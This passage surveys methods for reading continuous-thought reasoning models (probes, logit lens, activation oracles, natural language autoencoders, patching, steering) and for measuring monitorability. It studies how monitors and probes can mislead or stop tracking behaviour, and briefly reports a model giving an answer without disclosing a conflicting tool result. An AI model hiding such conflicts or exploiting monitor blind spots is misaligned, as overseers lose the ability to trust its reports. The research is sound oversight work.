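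In some models, little of the signal remains after the correction. Carmichael compared versions of Pythia, a family of models trained in nearly the same way at different sizes. Three versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, close to noise, while six others scored between 0.21 and 0.38. In one of the low-scoring versions, the signal was present early in training and then disappeared, even as the model got better at predicting text. A developer who plans to rely on probes would need to measure the signal during training, while there is still time to change the model.

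## Translating hidden states into words

A probe tests for one thing that its designers chose in advance, such as whether a model relied on a hint. A verbalizer turns a hidden state into text, which is meant to help an overseer who doesn't yet know what to look for. Methods range from a single multiplication with no training to pairs of language models that take a day or more to train. The more freely a method can generate text, the more the overseer needs an independent way to check whether that text is true.

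### The logit lens

The simplest method is the logit lens, which Lu and colleagues used on Huginn. The lens applies W, the model's word-scoring matrix, to a hidden state that the model never turned into a word:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here, norm rescales the hidden state h as the model does before its last step. The highest-scoring tokens are the translation. In Coconut, a continuous thought is a top-layer hidden state, so these are the tokens the model would most likely have written if it had been writing words instead.

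The lens isn't trained, so it can't have learned to make things up. But it outputs only a list of single tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that it misses anything that takes several tokens to write, as well as any information in the hidden state that doesn't align with the vocabulary. In one of their problems, 30% seems to have appeared as just 30. Someone also has to interpret a list such as "30, 20, 300", a step Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated for Coconut and CODI.

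### Whether the thoughts are needed

Translating a thought is of little use if the model's answer doesn't depend on it. The answers of Coconut and CODI depend little on their thoughts in logic puzzles, but do depend on them in arithmetic. For arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured this dependence in three ways. They cut the thoughts short and noted when the answer stopped changing. They replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which removes whatever is specific to the problem. They also trained separate models that could answer directly, with thoughts, or with written steps, and compared the direct answers with the answers that used thoughts.

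| Model | Share of thoughts used before the answer settled | Accuracy lost with average thoughts (points) | Gain from thoughts over a direct answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69% | 26.0 | −0.3 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 54% | 31.5 | 5.9 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 25.0 | −2.4 |

Three of the four models lost a great deal of accuracy when average thoughts replaced their real ones, so they depend on the real ones. On the logic puzzles, the same replacement changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the same model could answer with or without thoughts, only CODI on GPT-2 gained much from having them. Training can apparently teach a model to pass a calculation through its thoughts even if it could manage without them. That dependence is enough to make the thoughts worth reading for an overseer.

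### Correct steps behind right and wrong answers

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's first search works backwards from a known correct solution. It looks for the final answer, then checks whether the numbers that produce it appear among the ten highest-scoring tokens at earlier positions, and continues back to the first step. One problem asks how long Carmen takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut, 3 and 10 ranked near the top for the first thought, and 30 ranked first for the second. Then came 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70.

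When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the search found the complete solution 54% of the time. Counting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search use numbers from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models mostly store results without the numbers that go into them. The search succeeded on 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question and on 8% to 17% when it couldn't. As a control, the search looked for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length and found at least one in 2% to 8% of cases.

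The 93% is easier to reach than it sounds. The search ignores operators because the lens rarely shows them, and in a two-step problem like John's, the question already gives 3, 400 and 20, so the thoughts only have to contain 1200. Longer solutions were much harder to find. The rate fell from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2.

When the models answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, but the models represented an incorrect one more strongly. In one such problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so the starting amount was $60. The lens showed the correct total for the allowance, 40, and then the model's answer, 140, with 60 further down the list. The model had apparently added the 40 to the 100 instead of subtracting it. An overseer who saw only the answer 140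 could not have located the mistake so precisely.

An overseer usually has no correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a forward search that doesn't need one. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each thought as a result and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then changes numbers in the question to see which calculation gives the new result. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and a 10 appears later in the question. One of CODI's thoughts held 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When the 5 was changed to a 6, the lens showed 16, which matches 22 − 6 and not 6 + 22 − 10, which is 18.

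They tried three such changes per step on 460 suitable problems. When every step had to pass at least one of these tests, the search found a verified solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2. The figure fell to 84% when each step had to pass two tests and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the safest, because in Ali's problem the wrong sum also passed one test. The search succeeded up to 62 percentage points less often for wrong answers, so a failed search is some warning that the answer is wrong. Moving Coconut to Llama 3.2 1B lowered the rate by up to 49 points.

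Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational, since a model's hidden states can encode a number that the model doesn't use. They also suspect that the hidden states are readable because Coconut and CODI were trained on written solutions. A model that learned to reason in hidden states during pre-training might not represent its results with vectors close to those for the corresponding words.

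### A linear map to written steps

The logit lens only works if a thought already resembles a word. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tested a weaker condition, that some fixed linear map turns thoughts into the hidden states of written reasoning. They ran each problem once with continuous thoughts and once with the solution written out. For written step t, they took the hidden state cₜ at the end of the step and the average z̄ₜ of the thoughts that roughly correspond to it. They then fitted a map f to minimize

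loss = 1 − cos(f(z̄ₜ), cₜ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The map raised the cosine by 0.61 compared with using the thoughts unchanged.

The output of this map is another vector, so it still needs translating before anyone can read it. Some of the improvement may come from features that all written steps share, because a map that ignored the thoughts and always returned the average step could beat using no map. But Chang and colleagues compared how the two sets of vectors are arranged across problems, after subtracting the averages, and found a strong match, which a constant output couldn't produce.

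Both studies found that continuous thoughts carry information about the steps of an ordinary written solution and that simple operations can extract it. Their results agree less on how directly this information can be read. When Chang and colleagues applied the model's word-scoring step to the thoughts, the top-scoring token was correct 38% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with results from a search through ten tokens at each position, but it suggests that reading only the top-scoring token would miss a lot.

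They also draw a stronger conclusion, calling the thoughts "faithful" encodings of the reasoning, but a map can recover a step from a thought that doesn't affect the model's answer. In their tests, removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers, so most answers didn't depend on them. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B depended on its thoughts similarly little, while both CODI models depended on theirs much more.

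### Decoders trained with the model

A developer can also build the translator into the model's training, as SIM-CoT does with a decoder that learns to write each reasoning step from the corresponding hidden state. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) describes PLaT, which has a planner that works in hidden states and a separate decoder that learns to reconstruct text from them. The decoder can print the intermediate steps for inspection at any time, and the planner never receives the printed text.

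Because of that separation, reading the plan doesn't change it, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the printed steps are right. Unlike a written chain of thought, the printed text isn't fed into the next step, so the decoder could print 1300 while the planner continued from a vector that held 1200.

A natural way to check the decoder is to compare its text with written solutions to problems it wasn't trained on. But a decoder trained on thousands of solutions can also predict a likely next step, and may print one when the thought is unclear. Running it on a blank thought, or one from a different problem, would show how much of its accuracy comes from the thought.

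### Models that answer questions about hidden states

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer free-form questions about another model's hidden states, whereas the translators described so far produce tokens or solution steps. To make a training example, they might tell the target model to imagine being a pirate, then add an unrelated question about the color of the sky. They record the target model's hidden states and put them into a copy of that model in place of ordinary word embeddings, followed by a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" The copy learns to answer "Like a pirate". Another language model wrote the 16,732 examples.

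The copy could simply recover the word "pirate" from the instruction's own hidden states. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues often withheld those states and supplied only the ones from the question about the sky, which still contain some information about the instruction because of attention.

The researchers tested the method on personas they had chosen, so they knew the right answers. The target model secretly played one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the translator's training. Given only hidden states from the user's side of the conversation, the translator identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which was given the whole conversation. On an easier list of well-known figures, the lead was 2.7 points.

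Activation oracles extend this approach to more kinds of training data. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe combines the LatentQA examples with yes-or-no classification tasks and a task of predicting the words before or after the point the hidden states came from. The last task needs no human labels because the text supplies the answers. The original *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million examples, and training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model. An oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer, and in 5% of its training data it predicts the next step in a chain of thought.

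An oracle can produce an answer to almost any question, even when the hidden states don't contain enough information to answer it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites earlier findings that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and that about half of their free-text answers on a set of safety tasks were too vague to check.

### The data-processing inequality

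Information theory limits what any of these translators can deliver. Let R be the fact about the reasoning that the overseer wants to know, H the hidden state and T the text. If the translator works only from the hidden state, R can affect the text only through H:

R → H → T

The mutual information I(R; H) is the number of bits by which knowing H reduces uncertainty about R. The data-processing inequality is

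I(R; T) ≤ I(R; H)

The proof adds up what H and T together reveal about R in two different orders:

I(R; H) + I(R; T | H) = I(R; T) + I(R; H | T)

Once H is known, the text adds no information about R, so the second term on the left is zero. The inequality follows because the last term can't be negative.

Suppose a model calculates John's 60 days in half of its runs and copies the 60 from a hint in the other half, so R carries one bit of information. Suppose the only trace of this in the hidden state is a feature that is on in 80% of the copied runs and off in 80% of the calculated ones. The hidden state then contains about 0.28 bits of information about R, and no translator working from it can identify the right case in more than 80% of runs. The translator can still write "The model multiplied 3 by 400 and divided by 20" without indicating any doubt.

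A translation can still be useful, since nobody can read 4,096 numbers directly. The danger is that the translator can add things that are not in the hidden state. A language model has learned how people solve such problems, but it learned this before the run began, so that knowledge is no evidence of what happened in the run. If the translator is also given the prompt, it has a second source, and the inequality then applies to the prompt and the hidden state together.

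Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this problem occurs in practice. On a standard test with questions such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA translator for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly, and so did the same language model when given the original text and no hidden states. The researchers could also often reconstruct the input text from the hidden states, and answers based on that reconstruction were about as accurate for most of the questions. When the translator had knowledge that the target model lacked, it tended to make up answers from its own knowledge.

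For John's problem, a translator might therefore recover "3 books, 400 pages, 20 a day" from a hidden state, calculate the answer itself, and present its own steps as the model's. It would produce the same text if the model had copied the answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

An overseer who uses an oracle still has to choose the questions, and a question can suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that works without questions. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied it to three of the company's Claude models. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state h into a short description. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and must produce a vector ĥ as close to h as possible.

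Training has two stages. Claude Opus 4.5 first writes summaries of text snippets, imagining what a language model would be attending to at the point where each snippet ends. Both copies learn from these summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and a penalty keeps its style close to the original summaries. The result is measured as the fraction of variance explained:

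FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always returning the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its hidden states indicated that it had worked out 491 in advance and fallen back on that number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this by tracing which internal features contributed to the answer. They recommend using such descriptions mainly to generate hypotheses to check by other means.

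Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the hidden state, not that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "The model is checking its work" when a model was about to divide. The reconstructor would learn to turn that phrase into the right vector, and the reconstruction score would be high even if the model never checked anything.

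Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the exact wording carried little hidden information. But paraphrasing and translation would preserve a false phrase about checking just as well as a true one.

### Invented descriptions and known answers

Given the thought that holds 1200 in John's problem, a verbalizer might write: "The trilogy has 1200 pages in total, and the model is considering whether John rests at weekends." The first half contains a real result and an embellishment, and the second half is invented. If a researcher changes 400 pages to 500 in the problem, the total in the description should become 1500. If the verbalizer also mentions weekends when given a blank vector, that detail came from the verbalizer.

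Real descriptions go wrong in the same way. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave one model a sentence stating that a singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer correctly identified the text as being about somebody's real name, but supplied the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The researchers could tell that all three were made up because they had the source text.

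They had a language model check each claim from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for public models in the same way. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet from the descriptions alone, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The failure rate is high partly because of how the test works, since a claim about what the model expects next may be accurate without appearing in the source. This does not explain the contradicted claims, such as the singer's names.

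Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders for three public models and found that fabrication and bad writing in the descriptions increased as reconstruction improved. In the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. They advise trusting broad themes over details, and claims that recur at neighboring tokens over claims that appear once. A continuous-thought model with six thoughts has far fewer neighbors to compare, and each thought may be doing a different job.

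Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test with known answers in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*. They trained a LatentQA-style verbalizer on CODI's thoughts and asked it to pick CODI's final answer from four candidates. The verbalizer never saw the math problem, but it was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a reader given blank states and 24.5% for a method that put the thoughts into a language model without training it.

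The wrong candidates could include the correct solution to the problem. CODI got more than half of the test problems wrong, so a verbalizer that solved the problem itself would often have picked the wrong candidate. The result is therefore good evidence that the verbalizer was reading CODI's own answer. A second question was whether a given number, such as 1200, occurs in the reference solution. The verbalizer scored 76.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, but the reference solution is not a record of what CODI did.

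Wang and colleagues also built a small reader that can only choose from a list of answers. It matched the verbalizer to within a percentage point on both questions, using less than 1/400 of the computation. An overseer who can list the possible answers therefore has little reason to use a verbalizer. A verbalizer's advantage is that it can answer open questions, but researchers seldom have known answers to check those responses against.

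## Checking that a reading reflects the computation

A probe or verbalizer can correctly report what a hidden state contains and still mislead an overseer about how the model reached its answer. Information is decodable if some procedure can recover it from the hidden state, but the model uses it only if changing it would change what the model does. In John's problem, a thought could hold 1200 while the model copies the 60 from a hint. An overseer whose probe correctly read 1200 might then wrongly conclude that the model had divided 1200 by 20 to get 60.

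Jin and Rinard explain the difference with an office where the weather affects the forecast, and both affect whether employees bring umbrellas. Watching the office can't settle how much the forecast matters, because forecasts of rain mostly come on rainy days. Somebody would have to make the weather station forecast sun on a rainy day and count the umbrellas:

effect of forecast = E[umbrellas | rain] − E[umbrellas | rain, do(forecast = sun)]

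The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable instead of observing it. An overseer with full access can set a hidden state in the same way. Interventions take more work than readings, so it makes sense to start with easier checks that can expose a bad probe.

### Control labels and untrained models

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe a second time on random labels. In their control task each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it. The labels mean nothing, so any success should come from the probe's own ability to memorize. They call the gap selectivity:

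selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

A probe with 90% accuracy on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy on real labels is weak evidence about the model.

A control for a probe should preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written solution will make an otherwise failing run without reasoning succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. Probes on continuous thoughts need the same control, because a property may be more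 common at the second thought than at the fifth.

Control labels can also mislead, because a high score on them can come from information in the hidden states as well as from a powerful probe. If each word always has the same random tag, a probe can look up the tag from a hidden state that identifies the word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that this type of probe learned the least by itself.

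A second check that takes little compute is to run the probe on an untrained copy of the model with random weights, as Lam-Muir did. If a probe passes both checks, we can say that training put information about the property into the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it.

### Matched models without latent feedback

The next check compares the latent reasoner with a model trained in nearly the same way but without the mechanism thought to produce the pattern. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, built such models for Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Their "pause-as-thought" model follows Coconut's format and staged training but fills the thought positions with learned vectors that are the same for every problem, so nothing returns from the top layer to the bottom. A second control, called mixed Coconut here, keeps the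 feedback but draws a different training stage 30% of the time. They also forced thought positions into a base model with no latent training and into a model trained on written steps.

They first tested Hao and colleagues' claim that Coconut searches several paths at once on logic puzzles. After each thought, they measured how much probability the model gave to each candidate at the next level of the puzzle. On GPT-2, Coconut's top candidate was correct in 63.8% of puzzles before any feedback and 92.9% after four steps. The pause model, which has no feedback, rose from 65.1% to 97.3%, while mixed Coconut, which does, fell from 90.7% to 70.9%. The later figures come from fewer and deeper puzzles. On Llama, the pause model again matched Coconut, but mixed Coconut no longer declined. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* also found no sign that Coconut holds several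 paths at once.

Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to each thought on arithmetic problems and counted how often the top token matched an intermediate result in the written solution. The table shows that rate and the accuracy on the same problems, both with the thoughts and after removing them, as percentages.

| Model | Thoughts matching a written result | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
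|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought, GPT-2 | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Mixed Coconut, GPT-2 | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.5 | 41.8 | about 25 |
| Pause-as-thought, Llama | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Coconut, Llama | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Mixed Coconut, Llama | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI, Llama | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

Among the GPT-2 models, the most readable was the least accurate, and among the Llama models, the least readable was the most accurate. Base Llama, which had no latent training, scored 30.7% on readability, about the same as CODI. Base GPT-2 scored only 0.4%, so the lens doesn't find results in every model.

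The averages somewhat understate how readable CODI is. On GPT-2, 70% to 75% of its thoughts match at every other position, and under 1% match at the positions between. At its best positions, CODI is more readable than the pause model, which stays between 59% and 66% throughout. Aswal and colleagues also found a weaker alternation in Coconut and in the model trained on written steps, but on Llama even CODI's alternation was no longer strict. The pause model still shows that readable intermediate results don't require feedback, so an overseer who finds 1200 in a thought can't take it as evidence of a latent reasoning loop.

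### Removing and replacing latent steps

The last column of the table shows the results after Aswal and colleagues deleted the thoughts. Coconut on GPT-2 lost 28 points and CODI about 17, so both depend on having something at those positions. As in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, the models hardly needed their thoughts on the logic puzzles. Only mixed Coconut on GPT-2 lost more than a fraction of a point, dropping from 96.0% to 91.8%.

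Mixed Coconut did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, which Aswal and colleagues don't explain. This may be because its training kept returning to early stages with written solutions, so it writes out the steps when it has no thoughts. Its accuracy without thoughts, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% of the GPT-2 model trained on written steps. If the model does write out the steps, removing the thoughts switched it to another method and didn't measure what the thoughts contributed.

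A large drop in accuracy after removal can be misleading too, because it shows only that the model needs the slot that holds its latent states. Testing whether it needs the contents requires replacing them. *CALR* (2026) reports both kinds of test on a latent reasoner called RoT. Removing or randomizing its latent states cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but RoT still scored 0.42 with latent states from a different problem and 0.43 with constant ones. It needs a familiar kind of vector in the slot, but which problem the vector came from makes little difference.

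In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the replacement test on larger models. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason both in writing and with five Coconut thoughts, then swapped the reasoning between multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Written steps, before → after swap | Coconut, before → after swap | Answers changed, written / Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
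| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 52.8 / 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 73.1 / 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 62.3 / 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 74.9 / 23.1 |

Zhang and colleagues call Coconut's thoughts placeholders. That fits the accuracy figures, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed, so the thoughts had some influence, even though they didn't help the models answer correctly. The models had learned to use thoughts on a set of logic problems rather than the general-knowledge questions in this test, so the thoughts may never have been useful for these questions.

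### Patching a state from another problem

Patching is a more precise kind of replacement in which the researcher picks a source state with known contents and predicts the new answer beforehand. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) calls this a flip-to-target test. The predicted answer is much less likely to appear by accident than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage lowers accuracy but little of it produces that particular answer.

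Suppose a probe reads 1200 from a thought in John's problem, and an overseer wants to know whether the model uses that number. The overseer runs the model on a second problem, about 2 books of 700 pages read at 35 pages a day, and copies the corresponding thought, which encodes 1400, into John's run. If the model takes the number from that thought and divides it by John's 20 pages a day, the answer should change from 60 to 70.

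The second problem uses a different reading speed so that its own answer, 40, differs from the 70 expected if the copied state carries only the 1400. If John's run now gives 40, the copied state probably carried a finished answer along with the 1400. If both problems had the same reading speed, the answer would be 70 in either case. The overseer should also patch in a 1200 from another problem, such as 4 books of 300 pages, and check that the answer stays at 60.

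If the answer stays at 60 after the overseer patches in the 1400, the simplest conclusion is that the model doesn't use the 1200 in that thought. It may have copied the 60 or worked it out again from the question. But it may also have a second copy of 1200 at another thought or in the stored data that attention reads, so the overseer has to patch those places too before calling the step unused. If the answer becomes something unrelated, such as 13, the patch has disrupted the model without showing what the thought does.

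Researchers ran this kind of test in 2025 on a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, using 20 story templates with two intermediate results each. In one template, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. Using the logit lens, the researchers found the first result, 8, at the third latent vector and the second, 16, at the fifth. Accuracy didn't change when they replaced either vector with an average from problems that had the same intermediate values. When they used averages from problems with different values, accuracy fell noticeably, but only at those two positions.

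They then overwrote only the fifth vector with one for a different second result. The model gave the predicted new answer in only a minority of cases, but much more often than after a random replacement. The question was unchanged and still pointed to the old answer, so we would expect a modest rate if the model combines the question and the vector.

To test whether a model uses the intermediate values in its hidden-state thoughts, researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the question's hidden states over many versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while thoughts with different values didn't help at all. This is good evidence that the model uses those values in short problems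 with a fixed structure.

*SCIT* (2026) got stronger effects from a broader patch, which covered the last thought's hidden state and some of the values that attention stores. CODI on GPT-2 gave the predicted answer about 97% of the time when the source problem had the right values and 1.7% of the time when the source was random. After a random patch, the model kept its original answer in 2.3% of runs, and at least 84% of its answers were neither the original nor the predicted one. Accuracy on the original problem would therefore have collapsed under both patches.

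Aswal and colleagues used patching in the other direction. They gave the model a different question, which ruined its answer, then restored hidden states from the original run and measured how far the output returned to normal:

recovery = 1 − (distance after patching / distance before patching)

The distance is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the original run. For Coconut on GPT-2, restoring all the thoughts reduced the distance on arithmetic from 10.2 to 3.2, recovering 69%. Restoring the whole question instead recovered 52%. On the logic puzzles, restoring the thoughts recovered about 7%, and restoring the question recovered 90%. For CODI, restoring the thoughts recovered 48% on arithmetic. So the thoughts can carry much of the answer on one task and almost none of it on another, even in models trained with the same method.

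Influence also varies between steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on Coconut and CODI one thought at a time. According to Aswal and colleagues' summary, the effects were uneven and could skip over neighbouring steps, so a successful patch at the fifth thought is no evidence about the third.

### Steering along the probe's direction

Patching replaces everything in a state, including much that the probe never measured. Steering changes only what the probe reads. For a probe with score σ(w · h + b), the smallest change that brings the score to a target p moves the hidden state along w:

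h′ = h + [(log(p / (1 − p)) − w · h − b) / ‖w‖²] w

Suppose w · h + b is 2.2, so the probe's score is 0.9, and w has length 2. Moving h a distance of 2.2 in the direction opposite w lowers the score to 0.1. If w tracks something that makes the model rely on a hint, the model should then follow the hint less often. If it follows the hint just as often, the probe was reading a direction that the model doesn't use.

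Zhang and colleagues tested this with a probe for whether a model was taking on a cheerful persona. On Llama 3 8B, steering the written reasoning raised the share of replies with the persona from 26% to 100%. Steering Coconut's thoughts raised it from 3% to 3.75%, and in the other three models the change was between −4 and +2 points. A probe for harmful requests showed a similar difference, except on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the success rates were 11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for Coconut. Written reasoning has an advantage in this comparison because it usually has far more than five tokens to steer.

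Steering always needs a comparison with random directions, since a large enough push in any direction breaks a model. Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in each thought to which the model's error on the correct answer was most sensitive. For Coconut on GPT-2 doing arithmetic, about 127 of 768 directions covered 95% of that sensitivity. Deleting them cut accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 34.6%. This is strong evidence that the thought's influence on the answer is concentrated in a small part of it.

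Amplifying the directions was less informative. On arithmetic, multiplying CODI's sensitive directions by 100 changed 40% of the answers, but doing the same to random directions changed 94%. On the logic puzzles, where removing the thoughts had no effect, amplifying Coconut's sensitive directions by the same factor changed 34% of the answers, compared with about 1% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues infer that influence is a matter of degree. These results also mean that a successful steering experiment shows that changing a thought can change the answer, but doesn't establish how the thought affects the answer in a normal run.

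This distinction weakens a more favourable reading by Chang and colleagues. Small edits aimed at the correct answer changed between 21.5% and 24.1% of their model's answers, over twice as many as removing all the thoughts did. But they computed those edits to have an effect. When they transplanted the entire sequence of thoughts from one problem to another, only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% for written reasoning.

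Aswal and colleagues also asked whether an overseer could judge the thoughts' influence without an intervention, by looking at how they change from step to step. This seemed to work on GPT-2, whose thoughts barely changed on the logic puzzles, where they mattered little, and changed more on arithmetic. The pattern didn't hold on Llama, so an overseer can't rely on how much thoughts change instead of patching. The researchers recommend finding out where the thoughts affect the answer before trying to interpret them, and they caution that even a successful intervention can fit several explanations of the mechanism.

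### Signals that the model doesn't use

A monitor can use a signal that has no effect on the model. For example, a probe can flag reliance on a hint by detecting a side effect of that reliance, just as someone in a windowless office can infer that it is raining from wet umbrellas. To hold back suspicious replies, an overseer needs only a signal that accompanies the behaviour often enough.

An explanation has to support predictions about what would happen if something were different. If an overseer believes that a model uses an intermediate value of 1200 to get the answer 60, they will expect an error in the 1200 to produce a wrong answer, and will try to repair the model there. If the model doesn't use the 1200, the prediction will be wrong and the repair won't work. The same mistake could lead a developer to delete a "deception direction" and believe the problem is solved, when only the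 probe's reading has changed.

A signal that the model doesn't use can stop tracking its behaviour without any visible change in performance. Further training is likely to preserve information the model needs to answer correctly, at least in some form, but it can remove a side effect without making the answers worse. Carmichael's finding that a probe's signal vanished while the model kept improving shows that this can happen. A change in the prompts can also make a probe unreliable, even without further training. If a probe for reliance on hints has really learned to recognize phrases like "I think it's 60", it will raise false alarms when users write such phrases and the model ignores them.

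Zhang and colleagues show that a model can learn to rely on a convenient cue and then do badly when the cue is missing or misleading. They trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on questions paired with a passage related to the correct answer. Its accuracy was close to 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a passage, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without such passages stayed slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

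They attribute this to the latent thoughts, because errors that followed the cue rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written steps, to nearly 100% from the second round on, when latent thoughts were introduced. But the second round also gave the model more practice with the cue, and they report no model trained for as long on the same passages with only written steps. Whatever the cause, a probe that detects the passage and a probe that detects a well-founded answer would get the same score if they were tested only on questions with helpful passages.

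## Latent and written reasoning compared as sources for a monitor

Researchers can compare hidden states and written reasoning by counting how often each lets a monitor reach the right verdict, since a monitor can use even signals that the model itself doesn't use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. To measure monitorability, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model did.

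### Measuring monitorability with an intervention

An intervention test, such as the hint test described earlier, provides such cases by changing the model's input. Researchers can run John's problem many times without a hint, then many times with "I think it's 60" added. If the model answers 60 much more often with the hint, the hint must have caused some of those answers. The monitor has to detect the hint's influence from the hinted runs alone.

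Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain how OpenAI scores such tests. If p₀ is the share of runs that show the behaviour without the hint, and p₁ the share with it, the total effect is

TE = p₁ − p₀

Suppose the model gives the answer 60 in 9 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 with it. The total effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Dividing by p₁, the rate with the hint, gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the hint accounts for about 15 of the 24 answers, and the model would have given the other nine without it. Expecting a monitor to flag all 24 would be unfair, and OpenAI's score for these tests takes this ratio into account.

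Process tests and outcome tests don't need a hint. In a process test, the problem has only a few valid solutions, for example because it requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can measure directly, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

OpenAI summarizes a monitor's performance as

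g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the monitor caught 80% of the cases and correctly passed 90% of the rest, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it never passes an honest answer. One that flags a random share q of the answers scores q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. This score can't be compared directly with AUROC, because it applies to a monitor's yes-or-no verdicts, whereas AUROC covers every threshold.

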